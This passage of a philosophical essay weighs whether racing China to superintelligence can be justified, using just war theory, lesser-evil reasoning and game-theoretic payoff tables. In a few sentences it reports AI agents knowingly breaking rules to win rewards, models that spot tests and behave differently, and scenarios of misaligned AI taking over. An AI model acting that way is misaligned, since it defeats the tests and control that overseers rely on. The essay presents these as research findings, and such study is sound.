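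Some of these acts are far more serious than others. A danger that excuses delaying the regulation of AI companies might come nowhere near excusing an attack on a data centre, so showing that there is an emergency is not enough to excuse all of them.

### Just preparation for war

Traditional just war theory offers little guidance on most of these acts, because they happen in peacetime. Some philosophers and lawyers want to extend the theory to *jus ante bellum*, or just preparation for war. The philosopher Harry van der Linden asks how states should prepare for possible conflicts so that they start, fight and end any war justly.

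*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (Regan and Davidovic, 2023) applies this idea to weapons that use AI in choosing targets. It argues that a state may develop such weapons to protect its people, but must test them rigorously before deploying them and review whether they can comply with international law. The state must also avoid setting off a security dilemma, in which one state's weapons make others feel less safe, so they rush to deploy their own without proper tests.

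Regan and Davidovic think AI makes this dilemma especially likely. Nobody can tell how good a weapon's software is by looking at the weapon, and any estimate soon goes out of date. The same technology has many civilian and military uses. Governments also lack the shared experience that helped the superpowers negotiate during the Cold War, and they may fear that an attack at machine speed would leave them no time to respond. Regan and Davidovic therefore advise states not to describe their systems as an unprecedented decisive advantage or declare an "AI arms race". The Trump administration's plan, *Winning the Race*, is hard to reconcile with that advice.

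Their argument is about weapons, not AI in general, though they accept that rivals may find general-purpose AI threatening too. The argument extends naturally to a race for superintelligence. If fear of better drones can lead a rival to skip tests, its fear of a decisive strategic advantage should be even stronger.

Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, finds that international law only weakly regulates four kinds of military preparation: developing and stockpiling arms, placing forces or malware in advance, gathering intelligence, and training. The United Nations (UN) Charter prohibits threats of force, but lawyers have never settled what counts as one, and they disagree about whether cyber intrusions violate sovereignty. War crimes require a connection to an armed conflict. The crime of aggression covers planning and preparation, but its threshold is so high that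 prosecutors could rarely use it against ordinary military preparations.

Lubin also reports an objection from the philosopher Roger Wertheimer, who suspects that writers on just preparation start with policies they already favour and then use the prestige of just war theory to promote them. That may be true of some writers, but the duty to test a dangerous system before using it doesn't depend on that prestige. It follows from the ordinary duty not to endanger people recklessly, and it is the duty a racing state would most often want to set aside.

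### How close a Chinese lead is

Estimates of the American lead in late 2026 vary. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Chinese labs are catching up by using less computing power more efficiently. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts think this only partly explains why the gap is narrowing.

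The figures are compatible, because a small difference in test scores can still take months to make up. The gap in computing power is wider. According to *The AI balance of power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's capacity in AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15 percent.

None of these estimates puts China ahead. To pose the danger described in the racing argument, China would have to catch up, pull well ahead, and turn its lead into the power to dominate. It may not be putting most of its effort into AGI. The researcher Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers cared more about efficiency, adoption and robots than about AGI. In the summer of 1940, by contrast, the German army had already conquered France and was across the Channel from Britain.

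However, the present gap may be a poor guide to how much time is left. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, as Amodei thinks it has since about the summer of 2026, a lead of a few months could grow very quickly. But the danger he sees as more immediate is a rogue swarm of agents, which would come from AI companies' own systems, including American ones, and racing would bring that danger closer.

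### Waiting until it is too late

The best reply is that by the time a rival's lead is visibly decisive, it will be too late to respond. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that people will probably recognise the decisive moment only in hindsight. The Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* adds that the comparison with nuclear weapons is limited because great powers may not be able to see their rivals crossing a threshold in AI. An atomic test is hard to hide, but a training run that produces a far better model may look like any other from outside.

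This is a good objection to a literal reading of imminence. Suppose kidnappers plan to kill a hostage in a week, and today is her only chance to stop them. She may act now because she will have no later opportunity, and closeness in time is usually just evidence of that. If an intelligence explosion is possible, the last opportunity to prevent domination might come while the rival still looks fairly harmless.

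But the hostage knows about the plan and knows she will have no other chance, while a racing government knows neither. If the threshold is invisible, the government can't tell whether this month is its last chance or it has ten years, and it could claim an emergency in any month. Britain's emergency, on Walzer's account, was over by 1942, but an emergency over AI would have no recognisable end, at least until somebody won.

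The reply also supports China's case at least as much as the American one. A country that is behind, and whose rival openly seeks dominance, has more reason to think its time is running out. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the American advantage became durable. An American who accepts the reply must also accept it from a Chinese official. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* uses the invisible threshold to argue for a shared AI programme under multilateral oversight.

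The reply is a much more persuasive argument for early precautions that endanger nobody, such as protecting model weights from theft and making nuclear forces harder to destroy, but a government can justify those without an emergency.

### Domination or loss of rank

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lists advantages that might go to whoever builds AGI first, including influence over technical standards, access to new markets, geopolitical leverage and military superiority. Countries regularly lose markets and influence without any threat to their way of life. Britain lost its place as the leading power in the twentieth century and remained a free country. Even a lost war over Taiwan, though a disaster for the Taiwanese and a severe defeat for the United States, would not end the American political community.

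Permanent rule by a foreign dictatorship with an army of robots would meet Walzer's test of a threat to a community's "survival and freedom". It would meet Primoratz's stricter test only if it involved extermination or expulsion. The claim that a Chinese lead would pose this kind of danger to the United States therefore depends on whether the lead would let China dominate a country with thousands of nuclear weapons.

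The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Mueller, argues that AGI probably would not overturn nuclear deterrence. To do so, he says, it would have to make possible either a first strike that destroys a rival's nuclear forces or a nearly perfect defence against them.

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to succeed, and no one could rehearse the whole operation. The defender could make it harder by adding decoys or moving its weapons. Fearon mentions a colleague's suggestion that if the oceans became transparent to sensors, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Cyberattacks might disable a rival's communications, but probably only for a time, and a threatened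 state could isolate its systems from outside networks more thoroughly than it does now.

He thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Hypersonic missiles can change course at random, and not even a superintelligence can predict a coin toss in a private room without the necessary information. Even if a missile shield worked, the other side could smuggle bombs in, as traffickers do with huge quantities of drugs in countries that try hard to stop them.

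Fearon uses North Korea to show what deterrence can do. The country has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States, despite its superiority, also hasn't been able to make the Kim regime stop building them. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where the stronger side can throw the weaker. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win.

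Other writers are less confident. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) connects the gap to an old idea among military planners, a nuclear attack on the other side's nuclear forces. The Lowy Institute's commentary holds that AGI would give the first mover such a large advantage that mutual deterrence would break down, and each side would want to launch an unsafe system before the other did. That follows only if the winner takes everything, which is disputed. Aschenbrenner and others who expect an intelligence explosion at least describe how this could happen, through a huge workforce of automated researchers.

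Fearon's argument about testing is a strong answer to them, because even highly intelligent automated researchers could design a flawless plan on paper and still not know whether it would work against real submarines and crews. He also stresses that new weapons need factories, supply chains and thousands of decisions by people who disagree, though robots could eventually shorten that process. He published the chapter in September 2025, before the acceleration that Amodei describes, but most of the argument doesn't depend on how good AI was then.

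Fearon's argument does have gaps. He makes an exception for an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, and admits he doesn't know what anyone could do about that. He also concedes that AGI might make a first strike somewhat more promising, and that the countermeasures might bring dangers of their own. A leader might also attempt a first strike out of overconfidence, though Fearon thinks this unlikely.

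The largest gap concerns countries without nuclear weapons. Fearon expects AGI to have many ordinary military uses against them, so they would depend on an ally's willingness to run nuclear risks for them. Taiwan is therefore in more danger of losing its whole way of life than the United States is. An American government could say that it is racing to protect such places, but the emergency would then be theirs, so they should have a say in whether the race is worth its risks. They might prefer a slower race or none.

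Two think tanks treat the effects of AI leadership as unsettled. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, describes how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI emerges. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that winning the race does not guarantee economic, social or military benefits. A country also needs a "theory of victory" that connects better AI to an outcome it wants. The report describes six, but officials who say that nothing else matters have usually not offered such a theory.

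Ferguson, a historian, fears the race itself. He describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and compares them to the late 1950s and early 1960s. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the world close to nuclear war, and the United States later sought arms limits with the Soviet Union. Ferguson wants a new détente based on AI arms control. His comparison fits Fearon's view, in which neither superpower can safely defeat the other, better than it fits a contest that one side wins outright.

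### Alternatives to racing

Necessity has to be tested separately for each act. An advocate might show that the United States must keep up with China without showing that it must cut safety testing, let alone attack anyone. Several proposals from 2026 fall between stopping and racing at full speed.

Amodei's September plan would slow the improvement of AI without halting training. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. He writes that studying the risks of advanced AI with the models available then was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them what goes wrong. Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. But if that lead is anywhere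 near nine months, even someone who shares Amodei's fear of China should accept that the United States could use some of it for safety work.

In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk from AI depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it, and he rejected the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Parekh reports that a 14-day version of the speed limit Amodei wants in law already applies inside Anthropic. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were poorly received outside the company. Their unpopularity does not help the argument from necessity, because a state can fairly say that it had no alternative if its rival refused one, but not if its own government did.

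International efforts are at an early stage. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing where appropriate and shared warnings about serious incidents. The call has no deadlines, and neither the United States nor China signed it. That month, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year. Neither initiative is yet a substitute for national defence, but both show that governments have not exhausted diplomacy.

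A binding treaty would be difficult. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection edited for RAND, argue that military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors would need access to each country's military and economic secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards, such as distinct hardware, to make military AI recognisable. These standards could reduce fear on both sides but would not stop anyone from training a superintelligence.

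Abraham and colleagues use a simple game to show when restraint can last. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risks. In an invented example of such a game, suppose being first is worth 10 and being second 2. If both go at the baseline pace, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 6. A country that accelerates alone wins 80 percent of the time, so it can expect 8.4, minus its expected loss from the extra danger, which both countries face.

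If that cost is 2, accelerating alone yields 6.4, which is better than the 6 each country gets if both stay at the baseline pace. Both therefore accelerate and end up with 4. If the cost is 3, accelerating alone yields only 5.4, so neither has a reason to break an agreement. Each would still accelerate if it expected the other to, since staying at the baseline pace would then yield 0.6 instead of 3. At this higher cost, each country mainly needs assurance that the other won't accelerate, which verification could provide.

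The RAND model assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI, which is already part of the argument for racing. It still shows that the case for racing depends partly on what governments believe. Officials make restraint less stable when they insist that the winner gets everything, and shared evidence of the danger has the opposite effect.

The American government's own conduct is also evidence against the claim of last resort. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the think tank's work, reports that the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. Two of the think tank's researchers warned that these sales threaten a key American advantage. The policy may have commercial or diplomatic reasons, but a government that lets its rival buy the means of catching up has not tried everything else before taking grave risks to stay ahead.

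### Whether racing would work

Even if nothing else could prevent Chinese domination, racing would need a reasonable chance of preventing it. Primoratz requires very strong reasons to think that an extreme measure will succeed, and that requirement applies here too, because failure would harm many people who would gain nothing from success.

A lead may be hard to keep, because pulling ahead of the best Chinese lab this year might not help against a different one next year. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Fearon worries most about small groups using AGI to make biological or chemical weapons, and about campaigns of mass subversion. A national lead would do little about these dangers, because they depend on how widely the capabilities spread.

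In the RAND collection, Miles Brundage and Sarah Kreps disagree about speed. Brundage argues that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will worsen as AI improves. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI, when states may misjudge each other's progress, so a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Her argument gives some support to moving quickly, but only if rivals let each other see what they are doing, and states racing for a decisive advantage have strong reasons to hide it.

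China's reaction is the hardest problem. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, neither the United States nor China could dictate to the other by winning the race, so the danger would fall short of a supreme emergency for either. If he is wrong, each has a powerful reason to sabotage or attack the other before the other wins. Mueller adds that beliefs matter as much as facts, because a government may strike first if it merely thinks its deterrent is about to fail.

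Aschenbrenner's answer is a "healthy lead" of two years. But that is more than twice the largest recent estimate of the gap, and the United States would have to build that lead while a nuclear-armed rival could see it growing and understand its purpose.

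## Weighing the lesser evil

A rival's lead in AI might fall short of a supreme emergency and still be worse than the dangers of racing. An advocate of racing who argues this is offering a lesser-evil justification, which holds that someone may harm or wrong innocent people to prevent a much greater harm. In *The Lesser Evil* (2004), which applied the idea to terrorism, Michael Ignatieff argued that democracies may sometimes have to use coercion and deception, but should still regard them as evils and defend their use in public.

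### Overriding a right

Philosophers usually explain the idea with a runaway trolley. It will kill five people unless someone turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. That person has done nothing to lose the right to life, yet most people think turning the trolley is permissible, because five deaths are so much worse than one.

Killing in self-defence has a different basis from killing as a lesser evil. On the usual view, a murderer who attacks you forfeits the right not to be killed, so you do not wrong him by killing him if nothing gentler would stop him. In a lesser-evil case, the victim's rights are "overridden but not lost" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to War*). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021), the harm is still unjust to the victim even when inflicting it is justified.

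Self-defence alone cannot justify racing to AI dominance, though advocates of racing often talk as if it could. Even if Chinese officials were planning to dominate the world, and had forfeited some of their rights by doing so, the danger of losing control of AI would still fall on people who have forfeited nothing, such as farmers in Brazil and schoolchildren in Shanghai. Only a lesser-evil justification could permit a government to expose them to that danger.

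That is also more demanding than cost-benefit analysis, which picks the option with the best total of gains and losses. It would count economic growth, cures for diseases and slower ageing, all of which faster AI progress might bring, in favour of racing. But nobody may kill a bystander to make other people richer. Seth Lazar's entry on war in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jeff McMahan and Robert McKim's argument that benefits such as economic progress cannot make an otherwise disproportionate war proportionate. Lazar thinks this is probably true in practice but not in principle, since economic progress also saves lives. On that view, an advocate of racing could count the lives that earlier cures would save, but not the general increase in wealth.

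Lazar also allows a state to give some extra weight to its own citizens' interests. This helps an American advocate of racing less than it seems to, because a loss of control of AI would kill Americans too.

Most philosophers who reject consequentialism think a lesser-evil justification permits an act without requiring it. Frowe argues in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* that people are ordinarily required to act on such a justification when the harm would be for the sake of others. Turning the trolley is a rescue, and people have a duty to rescue others unless doing so would demand too great a sacrifice from them or violate someone's rights. If that is right, a government that says it is racing to protect the rest of the world is required to race if its lesser-evil case succeeds, and has no excuse for racing if the case fails.

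### How much worse the other evil must be

Threshold deontology is an attempt to say how much harm an otherwise forbidden act must prevent to be permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* gives the example of someone who may not torture an innocent person to save two others but may do so to save a thousand. In the simplest version, one level of awfulness overrides every prohibition. In the sliding-scale version, the threshold rises with the gravity of the wrong, so it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby.

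A single fixed threshold favours the racing argument. Permanent tyranny over billions of people would pass any threshold that a thousand deaths can pass, and beyond the threshold only consequences matter. A sliding scale, on which graver wrongs require greater dangers to excuse them, is less favourable because few wrongs are graver than putting everyone's life at risk. The sliding scale is also more plausible, since a danger great enough to excuse lying does not excuse everything.

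Both versions face the objection that any threshold looks arbitrary, since it is hard to say why it should be a thousand lives and not nine hundred. Both also have a strange result. If the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, it seems permissible to put one more person in danger so that killing an innocent person to save them all becomes permissible.

A state that provokes its rival into racing for AI dominance makes domination by that rival more likely, and could then use the greater danger to justify its own racing. Anyone who defends a threshold of danger above which racing is permissible should therefore measure the danger as it would have been without the provocation.

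### A worked example

Let r be the chance that a rival comes to dominate, and D the harm if it does. Let c be the chance of an AI catastrophe, and C the harm of that. Racing reduces r from r₀ to r₁ and raises c from c₀ to c₁. It is the lesser evil only if

(r₀ − r₁) × D > (c₁ − c₀) × C

The left side is the expected harm that racing prevents, and the right side is the expected harm that it adds. Since both sides count only what racing changes, the belief that a catastrophe is likely whatever happens is a reason against racing only if racing would make the catastrophe *more* likely.

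Suppose, using invented figures, that racing cuts the chance of rival domination from 0.30 to 0.10 and raises the chance of catastrophe from 0.05 to 0.20. If D is the badness of domination and C the badness of catastrophe, racing is the lesser evil only if 0.20 × D exceeds 0.15 × C, which means domination must be more than three-quarters as bad as catastrophe. Some people would accept that domination is that bad even when the catastrophe is human extinction, especially if the tyranny could never end. But the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the danger that the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind.

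So far racing only has to do more good than harm. A stricter test would require the expected harm averted to be at least three times the expected harm risked. Then 0.20 × D must be at least 0.45 × C, so racing passes only if domination (D) is at least 2.25 times as bad as extinction (C).

The multiplier of three is as arbitrary as any threshold. An advocate of racing could argue for a lower one, because a racing government does not intend anyone's death. But with these figures, any multiplier above four-thirds rules out racing whenever D is no greater than C. If the multiplier is three and D equals C, cutting the chance of domination by 20 percentage points would justify adding at most 6.7 points to the chance of catastrophe.

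The formula compares racing only with not racing, so it tests proportionality but not last resort. Lazar considers an alternative that is less harmful but also less likely to avert the threat, and asks whether it reduces the expected harm enough that we must accept the lower chance of success. Suppose a slowdown that both sides can verify would leave the chance of rival domination at 0.15 and the chance of catastrophe at 0.06. Racing instead would lower the first by 0.05 and raise the second by 0.14, so it would be better only if D were more than 2.8 times C. Even without a multiplier, the slowdown is therefore better for every D up to C, although it is less likely than racing to hold off the rival.

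### How racing adds to the danger

Much therefore depends on how far racing raises the chance of catastrophe. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the racing argument's assumptions that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and care most about survival. The paper examines what follows from these assumptions, but does not estimate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence.

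A system able to defeat the armed forces of the great powers could also defeat the state that built it, so losing control would be as bad as possible. Losing control would also be more likely. For a lead to be decisive, AI must improve so suddenly that other states can neither keep up nor interfere. Slower gains would spread to rivals, who would see the danger in time. But a sudden jump leaves the least time to find out whether methods that controlled weaker systems still work. So the stronger the case for step 1 of the racing argument, the larger both C and the rise in c. The winner would also have to get through the risk of war and the concentration of power at home.

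Katzke and Futerman call racing self-defeating, but this part of their argument shows only that the risks of racing rise with the benefits of winning. The benefits could still outweigh the risks. In their own example, the United States is 90 percent sure it can control a superintelligence, and believes there is a 20 percent chance China will build one if the United States holds back. If it regards subjection to China as no better than extinction, it will go ahead, because going ahead carries a 10 percent chance of disaster and holding back carries a 20 percent chance. Their conclusion also depends on the claim that both countries could hold back.

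Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is not even in a country's own interest. They list five ways in which advanced AI could kill at least 100 million people or do something comparably bad:

- AI whose goals conflict with human values takes over.
- A person or group that controls AGI uses it to dominate the world.
- A state goes to war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
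- Many smaller disruptions weaken societies until they collapse.
- People under competitive pressure gradually hand over decisions to AI until they no longer have control.

Technical work on alignment, which aims to make AI act as its makers intend, would remove only the first of these. The others also require laws, treaties and institutions, which take time and public debate. A race leaves less of both because it rewards speed and secrecy.

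They also argue that racing weakens the technical work. In a model they take from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, developers are safe as long as their AI stays below the level they know how to handle. Tests can show them when they are about to cross that level, but this is of little use to a company or country that cannot stop. And if a race doubles the pace of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

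An advocate can answer that safety researchers need powerful models, both to study and to help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this as one of the main arguments for racing. It would be a good answer if AI sped up safety research more than it sped up everything else, but a race makes that less likely because each side has reason to use its AI to build stronger AI.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) updates this argument. The three risks are losing the race, provoking a war and losing control. The paper points to AI agents that have knowingly broken rules in pursuit of a reward, and to leading models that can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers gave at least an even chance that power-seeking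 AI would emerge by 2043. This figure does not estimate c, because an AI might seek power and fail to get it. The paper adds that when several actors each decide for themselves what is safe, the least cautious one can decide the outcome for everyone, so a country gains little from being careful if a less careful rival finishes first.

Estimates of the danger differ enormously. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider loss of control the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. In their judgement, a government-led American race carries a high risk of loss of control, war and harmful permanent regimes, and a low risk only of misuse. Someone who shares their starting point would reject racing without any multiplier, while someone who thinks a race adds a one-in-a-thousand risk would find that it passes easily, even with a multiplier of three.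 If there is a threshold, such wide disagreement favours caution, because the state imposing the risk has to show that the benefit is several times larger than the harm.

### When both sides reason alike

The worked example held the rival's behaviour fixed, but if the argument is good, the rival can use it too. The table below extends the example to two countries in the same position. The figures are again invented, with the harm of catastrophe set at 100. The last two columns show the expected harm to the home country if the harm of domination is set at 60 or 90.

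| | Chance the rival dominates | Chance of catastrophe | Harm if D = 60 | Harm if D = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 30% | 5% | 23 | 32 |
| Only the home country races | 10% | 20% | 26 | 29 |
| Only the rival races | 60% | 20% | 56 | 74 |
| Both race | 30% | 35% | 53 | 62 |

If both countries race, each is as likely to be dominated as if neither did, but a catastrophe is seven times as likely. If D is 90, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both race, and the expected harm is 62 instead of the 32 it would be if neither did. If D is 60, a country does better by racing only if its rival races. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt.

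Katzke and Futerman think that a real race would be a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. With those payoffs, a country does better on average by holding back if the chance that its rival will hold back is more than one in nine. They conclude that inspections need not be perfect. They also expect inspections to be feasible, because a project to build superintelligence would need huge data centres that stand out from civilian AI. That expectation looks weaker now that AI companies build new models with help from models much like those they sell. As Katzke and Futerman acknowledge, it would weaken further if developers could train such a system across many smaller sites.

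Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same kind of game in stages. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and the other side gets 0. They first lower the payoff for racing together from 2 to 1 because of the risks, then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead may not be decisive. Finally, they raise the payoff for holding back together from 3 to 5 because cooperation has benefits of its own. In the final version, holding back has the higher expected payoff if the other side's chance of holding back is above one in three. In the table above, with D at 60, that chance would have to be above one in two. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs matters, so these fractions don't estimate how much trust a real agreement would need.

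Their conclusion depends heavily on the last change. Before it, racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the other side races. The move from 3 to 5 assumes that cooperation can be made to work, which advocates of racing deny. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have strengthened their case at the previous stage, where they leave the payoff for falling behind at 0, even though falling behind is less terrible if a lead may not be decisive.

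A trust dilemma also requires both governments to believe in the danger. If a president thinks that racing adds nothing to the risk of catastrophe, the right side of the formula is zero, so he will race even if he trusts the other side completely. Trump's view that the dangers would not happen is close to this.

The hardest case is a rival that will race no matter what. In the table, racing is then the better response at either value of D. But a multiplier of three would still rule it out. Joining the race prevents 0.30 × D and adds 0.15 × C, so racing would be permissible only if D were at least 1.5 times C. Many people will find it hard to accept that a country must let a rival race alone and face a 60 percent chance of domination. They could lower the multiplier, or argue that the country that raced first bears much of the blame for the added risk.

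Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on this case because they think it is unrealistic. No country is certain to race, and racing makes a rival more likely to race too. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, but might feel compelled to if Americans kept insisting a race was under way. If they are right, an American decision to race risks moving both countries from the first row of the table to the last.

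### Whether a lead buys safety

Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead" is a reply to these objections. If the leader spends part of that lead on safety work, racing raises the chance of catastrophe by less than critics suppose. In the worked example, with D equal to C and a multiplier of three, the safety work would have to remove more than half of the 15 points that racing adds.

The reply has some merit if Amodei is right that time for safety work is worth more once models are advanced. A country that hurried early and stopped once its models were advanced could then be safer than one that moved at a steady pace. But it would have to gain the lead, keep it and actually stop.

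Getting the lead is dangerous because a rival that expects to lose has a reason to attack first. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival that understands the stakes and can see the project's progress will refrain from attacking only if it still thinks it can win. But then the race is close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety. A lead long enough to leave time for safety is therefore also long enough to provoke an attack. An advocate of racing could respond that nuclear weapons would deter the attack, but the claim that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage depends on its being able to overcome such weapons.

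The leader could also lose its lead to theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest would protect a company against a determined operation by a powerful state. In 2025 observers generally put AI companies at level two or three. If a rival steals the best model's weights, a two-year lead could shrink to the time the rival needs to get the model running.

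Finding the will to pause may be the hardest part. Every month the leader spends on safety brings its rival a month closer, so the fear that justified the race is also a reason not to pause. Rendall and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States would care about a safety regime, while the Trump administration has shown little concern about aligning superintelligence. The order on voluntary reviews of new models gave Trump a chance to use a little of the lead for safety, but he treated the lead as a reason not to. A later government might act differently, but nobody should count on the benefits of a pause that the leader hasn't committed to.

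Some safety work does not require a lead. Rendall and colleagues argue that no country wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect, because a method that makes AI reliably obedient could also make a rival's military AI more useful, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more powerful. But sharing would reduce the chance of catastrophe in both countries, and if it raised the chance of domination only a little, it would be easier to justify than racing.

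### People who have not agreed to the risk

Most of the people an AI race would endanger live outside the United States and China, and nobody has asked for their consent. This doesn't by itself rule out a lesser-evil justification for racing, because no such justification would be possible if consent were always required. In the trolley problem, most people would turn the trolley to save five people, even though the one person on the side track hasn't consented either.

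But it does limit what a racing government can say on other people's behalf. Lazar's entry on war in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a government may fight for its people's interest in governing themselves only if they have authorised it to, since otherwise it would act against the interest it claims to protect. The entry is about a government and its own citizens, but the point seems to apply at least as strongly to foreigners. American voters can authorise their government to take risks to protect American self-government, but not Brazilian self-government.

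Brazil might not even gain from the race. If the two rivals in the table are in the same position and neither races, each has a 30 percent chance of dominating, so a third country faces a 60 percent chance that one of them will dominate it. If the United States races alone, China's chance falls to 10 percent and the American chance rises to 60, for a total of 70. A third country that fears both equally is worse off, and it also faces four times the risk of catastrophe. The American race reduces the harm a third country can expect from domination only if that country thinks American domination would be less than two-thirds as bad as Chinese domination. Some countries surely would think so and others would not, and their own governments are better placed to judge than Washington or Beijing.

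A state that overrides people's rights still owes them something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology describes a view on which a duty that gives way to a weightier one can leave behind obligations to apologise or compensate. An extinction-scale catastrophe would leave nobody to compensate, so a racing state would have to meet those obligations beforehand, for example by telling other governments what its safety tests find and giving them some say over the pace of development.

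## Preventive war reasoning on both sides

According to the racing argument, a government should act before its rival becomes dangerous, because acting later will be harder. Governments have often started wars for the same reason. A pre-emptive war forestalls an imminent attack, while a preventive war stops a more distant threat, often a shift in the balance of power. Lawyers disagree about whether pre-emptive war is legal, but they agree that preventive war is not, so governments prefer to call their wars pre-emptive. In 2002 the Bush administration announced that it would act "preemptively" even if the time and place of an enemy's attack were uncertain. As McMahan argues in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, the administration was claiming a right to preventive war under a less contentious name.

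### Better now than later

The political scientist Jack Levy sums up preventive reasoning in *Preventive War* as "better now than later". A state that sees a rival rising fights while it can still win, because it expects to lose bargaining power, face growing demands and perhaps have to fight later on worse terms. A state pre-empts when it thinks a war it does not want is about to start and hopes to gain by striking first. A state acting preventively, by contrast, wants the war now and may try to make the other side start it. In Levy's account, German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first.

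Because war is so destructive, it is puzzling that the two states do not make a bargain they both prefer to fighting. In 1995 Fearon gave an explanation that political scientists call the commitment problem. The rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength once it has it.

Suppose two states share a territory that yields 10 a year for ten years, 100 in all. If they fight now, the declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning everything, and the war costs each side 10. The declining state can therefore expect 60 from a war (0.7 × 100 − 10), and the rising state 20. Both would do better if they split the income 65 to 35 for all ten years. But after the first year, the rising state's chance of winning a war goes up to 80 percent. It could then expect 62 from fighting over the remaining 90, but only 31.5 from the agreement, so it will insist on at least 62. That leaves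 no more than 28 for the declining state. Even if the declining state gets all the income in the first year, it would get at most 38 by waiting, less than the 60 it can expect from war, so it fights.

The two states in this example fight because nobody can hold the rising state to its word, even though neither has misjudged the other. That is why some writers on AI look for ways a leading state could reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that such measures might keep other countries from becoming worried enough to start a preventive conflict.

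Levy thinks the temptation to wage preventive war grows with the size, speed and permanence of the expected shift in power. A fast shift leaves little time to arm or find allies. The temptation is also strong when a rival is about to cross a military threshold, such as getting nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007 to prevent this. Levy adds that a world with two leading powers is more dangerous than one with several, partly because the declining state has fewer potential allies. An intelligence explosion in the United States or China would have almost all of these features.

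But states often let a rival rise. Britain did not fight the United States in the late nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it from getting the atomic bomb, though some Americans wanted to. Bismarck called preventive war "like suicide for fear of death". Levy also points out that a strike achieves little if the rival can rebuild within a few years. This is a serious problem for anyone considering an attack on an AI project, because destroying a data centre would leave the researchers' knowledge intact, and probably copies of their models too.

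### Fear as a just cause

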